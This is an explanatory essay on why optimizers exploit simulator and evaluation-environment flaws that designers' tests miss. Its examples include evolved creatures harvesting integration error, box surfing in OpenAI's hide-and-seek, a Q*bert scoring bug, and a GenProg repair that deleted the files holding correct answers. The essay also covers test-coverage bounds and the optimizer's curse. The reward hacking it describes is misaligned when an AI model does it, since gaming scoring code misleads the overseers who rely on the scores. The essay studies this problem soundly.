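# Why optimizers find simulator flaws that designers' own tests miss

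## What designers check in a simulator, and what an optimizer does in it

Simulator exploitation is when an optimizer gets a high score by using an error in a simulation, so the score does not carry over to the real world. It happens wherever computers search for good behaviour in simulation, including robotics, the automated design of machines and materials, and the training and testing of AI systems.

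A simulator is a program that computes what would happen next if an agent took a given action. It stands in for a target, which is the real setting or the true set of rules. Engineers write most simulators by hand, but a learning system can also build one from data, and that kind is called a world model. In AI testing, an evaluation environment is a simulator, sandbox or benchmark together with the code that scores what an agent does in it. A simulator flaw is any place where the simulator's outcome differs from the target's.

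Designers know their simulators have flaws, and they test for them before use. Searches still find flaws that the tests missed, because they reach situations that the designers didn't test.

### A walking robot

When a two-legged robot learns to walk in a simulator, its state is a complete description of the simulated situation at one moment. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compares a real biped, Cassie, with simulated versions of it. Cassie's state has 45 numbers: the position and orientation of the pelvis, the positions of 16 joints, and the velocities of all of these. An action is a set of motor torques. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the score is a single number for the whole trial, such as the metres covered in ten seconds.

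A policy's occupancy is how often it visits each state and takes each action there. A policy that keeps the robot standing still has nearly all its occupancy in a few upright states, while one that hurls the robot forward has its occupancy in states where the robot is in the air or on the floor. The policy determines its occupancy, which is in effect the distribution of states and actions on which running the policy tests the simulator.

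Suppose the simulator matches the target everywhere except in one state: when a foot slides with the ankle bent to its stop, the program wrongly moves the robot one centimetre forward. A trial has 1,000 time steps. An ordinary walk spends one step in the bad state and gains a centimetre over perhaps ten metres, which no one would notice. A policy that shuffles along with its ankle jammed spends 900 steps there and gains nine metres. The flaw is the same size in both trials, but the occupancy of the bad state rises from 0.001 to 0.9. Fidelity, the closeness of the simulator's outcomes to the target's, therefore means little unless designers report which states they measured it in.

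### How designers check a simulator

*Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) distinguishes verification, which checks that the program correctly implements the model, from validation, which checks that the model is accurate enough for its purpose across the conditions in which people intend to use it.

Unit tests are part of verification. A programmer drops a simulated ball from one metre and checks the time of the fall, or sets friction to zero and checks that a sliding block keeps its speed. Such tests catch errors in one component, on inputs someone thought to write down. They leave out most combinations. A collision routine and a routine that advances the motion can each pass their tests and still produce an error together when two corners of the same body meet at an odd angle. Sargent's list of techniques includes extreme-condition tests, in which the output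 should stay plausible for any unlikely combination of inputs, but a person still has to pick the combinations.

Recordings of the target allow a stronger check. Acosta and colleagues tested three popular robotics simulators, Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet, against 550 recorded tosses of a ten-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They started each simulator from the recorded initial state and tuned its stiffness, damping and friction to match the real paths as closely as possible. The average position error ranged from 13.5 per cent of the cube's width in Drake to 25.1 per cent in MuJoCo. They also compared Drake and MuJoCo with 22 recorded jumps by the robot Cassie, over a 50-millisecond window around the landing. They concluded that the simulators reproduced most of the motion and can be an appropriate tool for designing and verifying controllers.

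Cassie's feet did not slip in the recorded jumps, so the jumps could not determine the friction coefficient, and a wide range of contact settings fitted about equally well. Simulators with quite different settings would pass this comparison but could predict different motions as soon as a foot slid. For the cube, the best-fitting friction coefficient was 0.10 in Drake and 0.36 in Bullet, compared with 0.18 measured on the real table. Acosta and colleagues suggest that the fitted values may make up for effects that the contact models omit. A setting that cancels an error in the recorded motions may not cancel it in others.

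Very often, though, designers just run a sensible policy, watch the animation, and ask someone who knows the real system whether it seems right. Acosta and colleagues say that much of the validation of contact models in robotics still relies on visual inspection. This is a good way to catch gross errors, but Sargent notes that an observer can usually watch only a short stretch of simulated time and may miss some behaviours. The policies designers watch are also the ones they already expect. Sargent also cautions that accuracy under many tested conditions does not guarantee accuracy everywhere in the intended domain, and that checking the whole domain is often too costly. Designers test until they are confident enough, which is reasonable if the later use resembles the tests.

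### What the optimizer does

An optimizer is any process that looks for high-scoring policies. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) describes one, a program that created several hundred creatures out of simulated blocks, using coded instructions for each creature's body and control system. The program tested every creature at a task such as swimming and kept the most successful. It then copied, combined and randomly mutated their instructions to make a new population, and began again.

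Tim Taylor and Colm Massey later rebuilt the system on ordinary PCs. Their paper, *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers for Physically Simulated Creatures*, describes a typical run as 300 creatures over 50 to 100 generations, or 15,000 to 30,000 trials in four to eight hours. Reinforcement learning, the usual method for training robot policies today, instead adjusts a single policy after each batch of trials so that actions which led to high scores become more likely. A run can take millions of trials. A planner simulates many sequences of actions and picks the best one.

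All of these methods use the score to decide what to keep. Nothing in the loop compares a motion with a real one, and no step discards a policy for looking absurd unless a designer has added one. A person who saw a robot glide along with its ankle jammed would suspect a fault in the program, but the loop records nine extra metres and generates more policies like it.

### The swimmers

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018; published in a journal in 2020) contains the best-documented stories of this kind. The organizers asked researchers in digital evolution for first-hand accounts of surprising results, received 90 submissions and printed 32 anecdotes. They call the result a "greatest hits" collection, and it leaves out runs in which nothing odd happened, so it cannot show how often a search exploits a flaw. It does show that many groups, working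 on unrelated problems, have had a search exploit one.

In Sims's early attempts to evolve swimmers, his simulator at first used Euler's method, the simplest way of advancing a motion through time. It worked well for typical movement, but its errors could add up when movement was faster. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated error gave them free energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

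Lehman and colleagues give no equations, but a weight on a spring is enough to show the mechanism. Let x be its position and v its velocity, and let the spring pull it back with acceleration −ω²x, where a larger ω means a faster swing. Euler's method takes the velocity and the acceleration at the start of a short time step h and treats them as constant until the step ends:

new x = x + h·v

new v = v − h·ω²·x

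The energy per unit mass is ½(v² + ω²x²), and on a frictionless spring it should never change. With ω = 1, h = 0.1 and a start at rest from x = 1, the first steps are as follows.

| Step | x | v | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.5000 |
| 1 | 1.000 | −0.100 | 0.5050 |
| 2 | 0.990 | −0.200 | 0.5101 |
| 3 | 0.970 | −0.299 | 0.5152 |

The energy rises by one per cent at every step. On a plot of velocity against position, the true motion is a circle, and each Euler step runs along the tangent, so it ends outside the circle. When the two update rules are put into the energy formula, the cross terms cancel, and each step multiplies the energy by exactly 1 + h²ω². At h = 0.02 the energy grows by only 0.04 per cent a step, but in a plot from *The Failure of Naive Integration*, a course page by astrobytes-edu, it reaches about three and a half times its starting value after ten swings.

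Ordinary swimming did not reveal this because drag takes out more energy than the method puts in when limbs swing slowly. If drag slows the weight at a rate c, so that the acceleration becomes −ω²x − c·v, each step multiplies the energy by 1 − hc + h²ω², averaged over a swing. When c = 1, a real limb would keep 37 per cent of its energy after one second. In a simulator with a step of 0.01 seconds, a limb that swings once every two seconds keeps 40 per cent, and nobody watching would see the difference. A limb that swings five times a second should also keep 37 per cent, but the simulator multiplies its energy by about 4,900.

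The error was present in every step of every run. Drag masked the error as long as hω² stayed below c, or below about 1.6 swings a second in this example. A designer who tested only slow strokes would have seen small errors and a limb that came to rest as it should. The error is easier to exploit with small parts, because they are light and meet little drag, and the same force can shake them faster. The example uses a weight on a spring in place of a jointed body driven by its own muscles, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but do not reconstruct Sims's creatures.

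A shorter step slows the growth but doesn't eliminate it. IPPP Durham's lecture page *Harmonic motion* compares steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 seconds for a pendulum, and the growth appears with all of them if the pendulum runs long enough. With the drag in the example, a step ten times shorter raises the frequency above which the motion grows from 1.6 swings a second to about 5, but requires ten times as much computation. Another remedy takes less computation. If the program updates the velocity first and uses the new velocity to update the position, the energy oscillates about its correct value instead of climbing, as *Computation in Classical Mechanics* (2007) explains. This method also fails when hω exceeds 2, which for a frictionless spring and a step of 0.01 seconds means about 32 swings a second.

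### Three sources of flaws

The swimmers exploited a numerical approximation. The program did what Sims intended and his equations of motion were sound, but a computer can only advance them in finite time steps. In a later project in the collection, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells, which made the steps so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the program detected a collision. The force that pushed them out again sent the creatures drifting quickly across the floor. Taylor and Massey found the same weakness in a commercial physics engine, where some creatures moved so violently for the step size that their bodies flew apart. They counted the engine's warnings, aborted the simulations that produced the most, and concluded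 that an evolutionary search will almost inevitably run into such instabilities.

Coding bugs are different, because the program departs from what its author meant. Sims's jumping creatures exploited an error in his collision code that threw them into the air when two of their body parts touched at the corners in a certain way. Robert Feldt found another bug in 1997, when he evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier and almost immediately got near-perfect solutions. The controllers produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, and a landing with zero force got a perfect score for gentleness. Bugs can also survive long use by people, as one in the Atari game Q\*bert did for decades.

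The remaining source of flaws is deliberate simplification. Acosta and colleagues set up Drake and MuJoCo so that Cassie's feet touch the ground at points, whereas a real foot touches it over a patch and can resist twisting. The designers know this and accept it to gain speed. William Punch and a group of physicists found a more extreme case when they searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists' model of the forces between atoms was well vetted, but it wasn't intended for atoms in the same place, and the search put all of them at a single point.

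Each source of flaws calls for a different check. A careful reader can in principle find a bug by reading the code alone. Rerunning the same motion with a shorter time step reveals numerical error. A simplification passes both checks because the code and the arithmetic are right, and only a comparison with the target can reveal it.

A badly chosen score is a different problem from a simulator flaw. When Sims rewarded speed over the ground, evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. A real tower would fall too, so the fault was in the score, not the simulator. The two problems are harder to separate in an evaluation environment, because the scoring code is part of what the optimizer can exploit. GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, once earned a perfect score after a candidate repair deleted the files that held the correct answers.

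After Sims patched his simulator, evolution produced creatures that moved without violating the laws of physics. The physicists also patched their carbon model, but the next run broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. So it is an open question whether more testing or higher fidelity fixes the problem or only moves the flaws to states that nobody has examined. An environment is sound if a policy that scores well in it also does nearly as well in the target. It is a harder question whether any environment can stay sound against a searcher stronger than the people who built it.

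## The view that no test suite covers what search reaches

On one view, no amount of testing can make a simulator safe to optimize against, because a strong enough search will always reach flaws that the tests missed. The argument for this starts with arithmetic about two distributions.

### The tests' distribution and the policy's

Designers' tests visit some states and actions often and most of them never. Write ν(s, a) for the share of test steps spent in state s taking action a, and d(s, a) for the same share under the policy that the optimizer produces, which is its occupancy. Let e(s, a) be 1 where the simulator is wrong and 0 where it is right, and suppose the simulator is wrong on a fraction ε of the test steps. Then the fraction of the policy's steps on which it is wrong is

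Σ d·e = Σ (d/ν)·ν·e ≤ c·ε

where c is the largest value that the ratio d/ν takes anywhere.

If designers know that c is at most 5 and errors occur on one test step in a thousand, the policy is guaranteed to meet errors on at most five steps in a thousand. Without a limit on c, the test result guarantees nothing. For the robot with the jammed ankle, c is 0.9/0.001, or 900, and the policy meets errors as often as the bound allows. If the test walks had never jammed the ankle, ν would be zero in that state and c would be infinite.

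Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this for a policy's total cost. They consider a learner that samples a real system under ν, fits a model to the samples and then searches for a policy that does well in the model. If J is the total cost in the real system, the resulting policy π satisfies, for any rival policy π′,

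J(π) ≤ J(π′) + o + ½(c + c′)·H·ε

Here o is the amount by which π′ beats π inside the model, and ε is the model's average error under ν. The largest ratios for π and π′ are c and c′, and H is a constant that depends on the range of costs and how much the future counts. The bound is tight, meaning the two sides are equal in some cases. When all the data come from running one base policy, c can be arbitrarily large. The theorem is about learned models, but the inequality holds however the model was built, so it also covers a handwritten simulator with a measured error.

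Ross and Bagnell think the worst case is likely in practice. A model fitted to few samples from a region can badly underestimate the cost of being there, and the optimizer then steers the policy into it. Their example is a helicopter whose model is fitted to flights near the desired path, while the learned policy flies somewhere else.

Designers could instead spread their tests evenly over all states and actions. This keeps c finite, but c can be as large as the number of state-action pairs. In a board game with a few thousand positions, designers can check every one. But if each of the 45 numbers in Cassie's state took only ten values, there would be 10⁴⁵ states. Designers can also test the finished policy in the states it visits, which brings c down to one, but only after the search has found those states.

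### What 10,000 clean tests show

If designers run 10,000 test episodes and see no fault, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true fault rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but only for episodes drawn in the same way as the tests. This is because, with a fault rate of p per episode, the chance of seeing no fault is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that being confident that a failure rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε random episodes. In their example, a car company decides that one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to drive its cars for at least 100 million miles to show by random testing that they are good enough.

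Suppose a flaw appears only after six particular actions in a row, with ten actions available each time. A random attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering it. At one attempt per episode, 10,000 random test episodes have about a 1 per cent chance of triggering it at least once. A training run of 100 million episodes would trigger it about 100 times even if its actions stayed random throughout, and if the flaw increases reward, learning makes those six actions more likely. Real policies don't act uniformly at random, so the true chance could be much higher or lower, and a designer's scripted test might have no chance of triggering the flaw.

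### What more testing removes

Testing a large program for longer often disappoints, and Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) explain why in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*. A bug that shows up on a fraction Eᵢ of random tests survives t tests with probability e^(−Eᵢt), so its chance of surviving falls exponentially. But a large program has many bugs, with rates spread over many orders of magnitude, and testing removes the frequent ones first, leaving the rare ones. Brady and colleagues show that the failure rate of the whole program then falls only as k/t, where k is a constant, and that this fits bug records from IBM's mainframe operating systems.

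Their equations also imply that about N₀ − k·ln t bugs remain after t tests, where N₀ is the number at the start. With 100 bugs and k = 5, about 54 remain after 10,000 tests and about 42 after 100,000. The extra testing cuts the failure rate by 90 per cent but removes only 12 bugs. Ordinary users benefit from the lower rate because they rarely meet the remaining bugs. But an optimizer may need only one of them, because it can make the policy trigger that bug more often.

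The calculation so far assumes that tests are spread at random over the whole program. Real testers concentrate on the uses they expect or the parts they know, so bugs elsewhere remain. Brady and colleagues prove that debugging removes the smallest number of bugs consistent with the tests applied. They conclude that a tester's figures give almost no information about how the program will perform for a customer whose inputs are different. They also report from their own experience developing software that a second tester often quickly finds important bugs in a program the first has passed. They studied software and living species, not simulators, but an optimizer is like a customer who uses the program in very unusual ways.

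Even a tester and an attacker who search in the same way can find different bugs. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson imagines an attacker who tests a system for 1,000 hours and finds one bug, and a defender who has ten million hours of testing and finds 100,000. The chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug is only 10 per cent. If the defender found bugs no faster than the attacker, the defender would find 10,000 bugs and the chance would be about 1 per cent.

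### Why feedback beats sampling

The figure of 100 chance encounters in 100 million episodes applies to random sampling, and an optimizer can do far better. A random sampler gains nothing from a near miss. Suppose that each correct action in the six-action sequence raises the score a little. An optimizer that finds the first correct action, keeps it, and then works on the next needs ten tries on average for each action, or about 60 in all, compared with a million for random sampling.

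After a policy first succeeds, feedback also makes it succeed more often. If learning raises the probability of each of the six actions from 0.1 to 0.2, the chance of the whole sequence rises 64-fold. At 0.5 per action, the policy completes the sequence once in 64 attempts on average, and at 0.9 it does so more than half the time. Exploiting errors in simulated physics often brings gradually increasing rewards, as with Sims's swimmers, which gained more free energy by twitching faster.

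Uesato and colleagues measured how much guidance can help a search for starting positions from which a trained agent fails. One agent was a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. Random testing took a median of 110,000 episodes to make it fall. They then trained a network on the falls of earlier, weaker versions of the agent to predict which starting positions were dangerous, and tested the positions it rated worst. This search took a median of 33 episodes to find a fall. In a driving simulator, the median dropped from 1,000 episodes to 5. These were failures of the agents rather than the simulators, and the method depends on weak agents failing in ways related to strong ones. But the results show that an agent can pass 10,000 or even 100,000 random episodes and still have a failure that a guided search finds in a few dozen.

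Software testers also use feedback, in a technique called coverage-guided fuzzing. A fuzzer is a program that generates inputs for another program and checks whether they crash it. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input runs. It keeps any input that reaches new code and modifies the kept inputs to make more.

Suppose a program crashes only when its input begins with four particular bytes, each with 256 possible values. A random input has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of causing the crash. If the program checks the bytes one after another, each correct byte leads to new code, so the fuzzer keeps the input that reached it. The fuzzer changes one of the four bytes at random on each try and reaches the crash after about 4,000 tries on average.

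A fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code, while an optimizer keeps policies that score well. A fuzzer can therefore find a fault that wouldn't raise any policy's score. But a test can run every line of code without reaching every state. Sims's swimmers ran the same update rule at any speed, so a fuzzer guided by code coverage would not have kept an input just because it made a limb move faster. Nor would the fuzzer have detected the flaw through a crash, because the free energy didn't cause one.

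### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes a clear case of search finding behavior its designers didn't expect. Researchers at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Hiders scored 1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and seekers scored the opposite. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, but received no direct reward for doing so.

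After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and after another 10 million, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage.

After a total of 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the designers had let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were not on the ground. An agent standing on a box could therefore grip it and move it along, which a person standing on a real crate cannot do. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.

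Watching 380 million episodes at one a minute, without a break, would take more than 700 years. But the seekers did not have to rely on a lucky accident in all those episodes, because box surfing built on ramp climbing, which they had learned at an earlier stage, when climbing led straight into the shelter.

According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted chasing, hiding and forts but did not foresee box surfing. OpenAI wrote in its post on the project that some of the strategies were ones "we did not know our environment supported". Packt Hub, summarizing OpenAI's list, describes other exploits in which seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, and hiders used errors in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area.

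Hide-and-seek had no real-world counterpart to check the policies against, so these are flaws only compared with the physical world the designers meant to imitate. Baker and colleagues attributed box surfing to "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment".

### Q\*bert

The Atari game Q\*bert gives a different kind of evidence, because people had played it since the 1980s. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter applied a simple evolution strategy to Q\*bert and seven other Atari games. Their program started from one neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers and made 798 randomly altered copies. It played one episode with each copy, moved the network towards a weighted average of the best 50, and repeated this. Each training run used 400 processors for ten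 hours.

In one run, the policy finished the first level and then jumped from cube to cube, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the next level, but the cubes blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. The exploit was unreliable: the same network scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation episodes that differed only in how they began. That run averaged about 263,000 points, while the other two runs with the same settings averaged about 16,700 and 5,100.

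The BBC, in *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, reported that no human player was believed to have found the program's tricks. It quoted Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade original, as doubting that the arcade version would behave the same way. But in a forum thread that mckafka99 (2018) started, a player called FujiSkunk recalled that he had often met what he took to be the same bug when he moved the joystick between levels. He could never produce it reliably, and he didn't think he had ever noticed the extra points. Another player said he had reproduced it on his own console, which would mean the fault was in the game rather than in the researchers' emulator.

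Players posted these recollections after the news came out, and others in the thread had never seen the bug. But if FujiSkunk was right, ordinary play had reached the flawed state many times. He missed the points and could not repeat the moves, whereas the evolution strategy recorded the score of every episode and favoured the networks that scored high.

### Assumptions that designers do not notice

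Designers could in principle aim their tests at the cases a search is likely to reach, but they would have to think of those cases first. In *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) discuss a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction that can be exploited by the agent", rather than the bug itself.

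An abstraction leaves things out on the assumption that they don't matter. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a system that optimizes real traffic, whose designers wrongly assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. This example involves no simulator, but the designers' description of the task still doesn't match the world. The researchers suggest that such assumptions are often details that "simply never occurred to the designer".

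Tests and simulators may have the same gaps for the same reason. A programmer who never thought about a jammed ankle while writing the contact code is unlikely to write a test for one. Brady and colleagues recommend using different people for different stages of testing, to make the tests less alike. That helps with individual oversights, but box surfing came from a combination of individually harmless rules: agents could push themselves while off the ground, grab a box, and stand on one. With twenty such rules, testers would have to check 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to cover every combination of two or three rules.

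Krakovna and colleagues support their explanation with around 60 examples, but these don't include cases where an optimizer found nothing to exploit. Some flaws, like the simulated Cassie's point feet, are also deliberate simplifications rather than oversights.

### What search misses

By the coverage argument, passing every test does not guarantee that an optimized policy avoids exploiting simulator flaws. The policy will exploit a flaw only if the flaw raises the score and the search can reach it.

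A flaw can be practically impossible to find if triggering it takes a long sequence of actions with no reward along the way. If the six-action sequence were twenty actions long and gave no reward until the end, a random attempt would have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of success, and 100 million episodes would almost certainly miss it. This applies to a search method that learns only from the score. One that could read the simulator's code might find the flaw and work out the twenty actions directly.

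The search that found the Q\*bert bug also got stuck on much simpler problems. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs led to a policy that dived to the bottom and fired left and right until it ran out of oxygen. Chrabaszcz and colleagues explain that this policy scores far better than random play, so the program has difficulty leaving it for a better one. Even in Q\*bert, only one of three runs produced the very high scores.

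The hide-and-seek agents also needed a large search. Baker and colleagues varied the batch size, the amount of experience the program used for each update. With the default of 64,000 chunks of experience, the agents learned to lock away the ramps, the stage before box surfing, after 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours. With 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, they never reached that stage. Fewer stages also appeared when the designers randomized the environment less. These failures count against the claim that any optimizer will find the flaws in its simulator, but not against the claim that a strong enough search will, since the larger runs did find them.

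Human players knew of flaws not reported from the optimizer's runs. A commenter on Slashdot (2018) described a major bug in the Atari version of Q\*bert that lets a player pass straight through an enemy by jumping towards it at the right moment. This bug is not one of the two exploits that Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe. Tests and search therefore each cover flaws that the other misses.

Some flaws lower the score, so an optimizer's search moves away from them. Suppose a simulator makes the floor far too slippery whenever a robot takes long strides. Policies with long strides fall over, and the optimizer settles on a shuffle that works equally well in the simulator and on a real floor. The fault can't be detected from the shuffle's score, although a better gait was available. This loss appears in Ross and Bagnell's bound as c′, the ratio for the rival policy that the search passed over.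 A designer could find the error in an afternoon by sliding a block across the simulated floor at several speeds.

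## The view that picking the highest score selects for error

The coverage argument depends on a policy moving into states that the tests neglected. A second argument holds even if the simulator's errors are spread evenly across policies and average zero. It relies on the optimizer comparing many scores and keeping the highest.

A policy's simulated score is its true value in the target plus an error. Suppose engineers have 100 walking gaits, each of which would carry the real robot exactly ten metres in a trial. The simulator's errors have a standard deviation of half a metre and are too high as often as too low. The average simulated distance is then close to ten metres, and engineers who tested a few randomly chosen gaits on the real robot would find no bias. But the gait with the highest score will show about 11.3 metres, because the gaits differ only in their errors and the highest score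 belongs to the one with the largest overestimate.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of each option and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Someone who always follows the recommendation should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) treats this as the same failure as the winner's curse in auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, the highest bidder is often the one that overestimated its value most.

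The proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out in two steps. Call the option with the highest estimate the winner, and the option with the highest true value the best. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, or it wouldn't have won. The winner's true value is at most the best option's true value. Therefore

winner's estimate − winner's true value ≥ best option's estimate − best option's true value

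The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and the best option doesn't depend on them. The left-hand side is the amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds its true value, so this amount averages zero or more. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent.

The size of the effect does depend on such details. If all true values are equal and the errors are independent and normal, the winner's expected error is the expected maximum of n normal draws. Smith and Winkler give 0.85 standard deviations for three options and 1.54 for ten. Approximations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* put it at about 2.5 for 100 options and 4.9 for a million. The expected maximum is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations, so it grows slowly. Searching a million policies instead of 100 only about doubles the winner's expected error.

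### When policies really differ

Smith and Winkler call equal true values the worst possible case in a sense, since even perfect estimates couldn't distinguish the options. They also tried three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with errors that had a standard deviation of 1. When Δ is 1, the best option is chosen 73 per cent of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. When Δ is 3, it is chosen 98 per cent of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.07. These disappointment figures come from their 2007 correction, which followed a reader's observation that the original figures were too low because of what proved to be an error in the simulation model.

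In a large search, many policies are nearly as good as the best one, so such clear separation is unlikely. Suppose instead that the true values also follow a normal distribution, with the same standard deviation as the errors. If a policy scores well above average, then on average half of its apparent advantage is error. More generally, the share is σₑ²/(σₑ² + σₜ²), where σₑ and σₜ are the standard deviations of the errors and the true values. If the gaits average ten metres and both standard deviations are half a metre, the expected results are as follows:

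| Gaits compared | Winner's simulated distance (m) | Winner's true distance (m) | Best true distance available (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.1 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 11.8 | 10.9 | 11.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.4 | 11.7 | 12.4 |

The larger search still finds a better gait. With errors like these, it is right to pick the top scorer but a mistake to believe its score. An engineer who expected 13.4 metres would be disappointed, but would still have a gait that beats nearly all the others.

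Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior estimate of how good such options usually are. In the table, this halves every gait's advantage over the average, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A policy that scores 3 with a standard error of 0.5 then has an expected true value of 2.4, while one that scores 4 with a standard error of 2 has an expected true value of 0.8. Ben-Haim points out that someone has to supply the probability distributions. For a simulator, designers would have to know how large its errors are in states they may never have checked.

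### Luck and flaws

Part of a score's error is luck. A trial may begin in an easy position, or random pushes in the simulation may happen to help. Designers can remove this part of the error by running the winner again with fresh random numbers.

People who learn policies from recorded data face the same problem when they choose and evaluate a policy on the same records. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) explains that the optimization then selects for positive random errors, so the estimate is biased even if the errors average zero. One answer, in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), is to learn the policy on some of the data and score it on the rest. Another is to shrink the winning estimates. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that its version of this method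 reduced bias more than existing methods did in simulations and in evaluations at Meta.

None of this removes a simulator flaw. If the program adds a metre whenever the ankle jams, it adds a metre in every rerun. The Q\*bert policy's best episode was partly luck, but the bug also kept its average far above those of the other two runs. To measure the error caused by the flaw, designers need the target, or at least a second simulator with different flaws.

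### Shared errors and rare ones

The figures of 2.5 and 4.9 come from treating each policy's error as independent. In a real simulator, policies share many of their errors. If gravity is slightly too weak, every jumping robot jumps too high by a similar amount, so the ranking hardly changes.

Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, so the chosen option's estimate is too high on average. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overestimate is zero. For normal errors with a correlation of ρ between every pair, the expected error of the highest-scoring option is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the errors were independent. At ρ = 0.9, the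 highest-scoring of a million policies has an expected error of about 1.5 standard deviations instead of 4.9.

An optimizer's candidates are also often similar to one another. Each round of the Q\*bert search used 798 slightly altered copies of one network, which count as far fewer than 798 independent draws. But similarity between neighbours can help an optimizer reach a large error in small steps, as it did with Sims's swimmers.

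Bugs have the opposite effect, because they are rare and large. Suppose one policy in 10,000 triggers a bug that adds 100 points, and the simulator scores every other policy 0.01 too low. The errors still average zero and their standard deviation is still about 1, as with normally distributed errors. A designer who checks 100 random policies has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no error larger than 0.01, and would conclude that the simulator is very accurate. The winner among 100 policies has an expected error of about 1, compared with 2.5 for normal errors. But among a million policies, about 100 trigger the bug, and the winner's error is 100, compared with 4.9 for normal errors.

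With such errors, the top scorer is also a bad choice. If true values have a standard deviation of 1, the winner among the million is the best of the 100 or so policies that trigger the bug. Its expected true value is about 2.5, compared with 4.9 for the best policy in the search. If the bugs also differ greatly in size, the winner is the policy with the biggest bug, and its expected true value is no better than average, however large the search.

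The distribution of the errors therefore matters more than their average size. The normal case describes a simulator with many small inaccuracies, where the curse mostly inflates scores. The examples that Lehman and colleagues collected look more like the second case. A carrier landing with zero force, or a heap of carbon atoms at a single point, has a huge error that almost no ordinary candidate would have.

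### Portfolio optimizers as error maximizers

Investors encountered this problem well before Smith and Winkler named it. Mean-variance optimization uses estimates of each asset's return, risk and correlation with other assets to calculate how much money to put in each. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that the method's major problem is its tendency to maximize the effects of errors in these estimates, a criticism investors came to know as "error maximization". He warned that, without constraints, the method can do worse than splitting the money equally.

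A portfolio optimizer adjusts all the amounts together rather than picking one option from a list, so it can put extra money into every asset whose return is overestimated or whose risk is underestimated. *Error Maximization*, a book chapter, says that adding asset classes usually makes this effect worse. A policy in a simulator can likewise benefit from several simulator errors in a single trial.

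Researchers disagree about how much this harms portfolios. The same chapter lists the claim that optimized portfolios are hypersensitive to input errors as a fallacy, and Kritzman had argued in 2006 that the label was hype. In a comment on Kritzman's paper, Michaud (2019) reran its two examples. He treated Kritzman's inputs as the true values, simulated 60 months of returns from them, and optimized portfolios using inputs estimated from those returns. He then used the true values to score the portfolios on return, with a penalty for risk.

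For eight countries with nearly identical returns, at the middle level of risk aversion, a portfolio optimized on the true inputs scored 3.3, an equal split scored 3.0, and portfolios optimized on estimates averaged 1.3. In the other example, with four assets whose estimates were very different, the optimized portfolios did about as well as an equal split. This fits Smith and Winkler's finding that errors do the most damage when the options are hard to tell apart. Michaud runs an investment firm, and his comment recommends a method named after him. His 1989 paper was milder than its reputation. In it, he judged mean-variance optimization superior to many ad hoc techniques and suggested adjusting the inputs and adding constraints.

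### Simulation optimization bias

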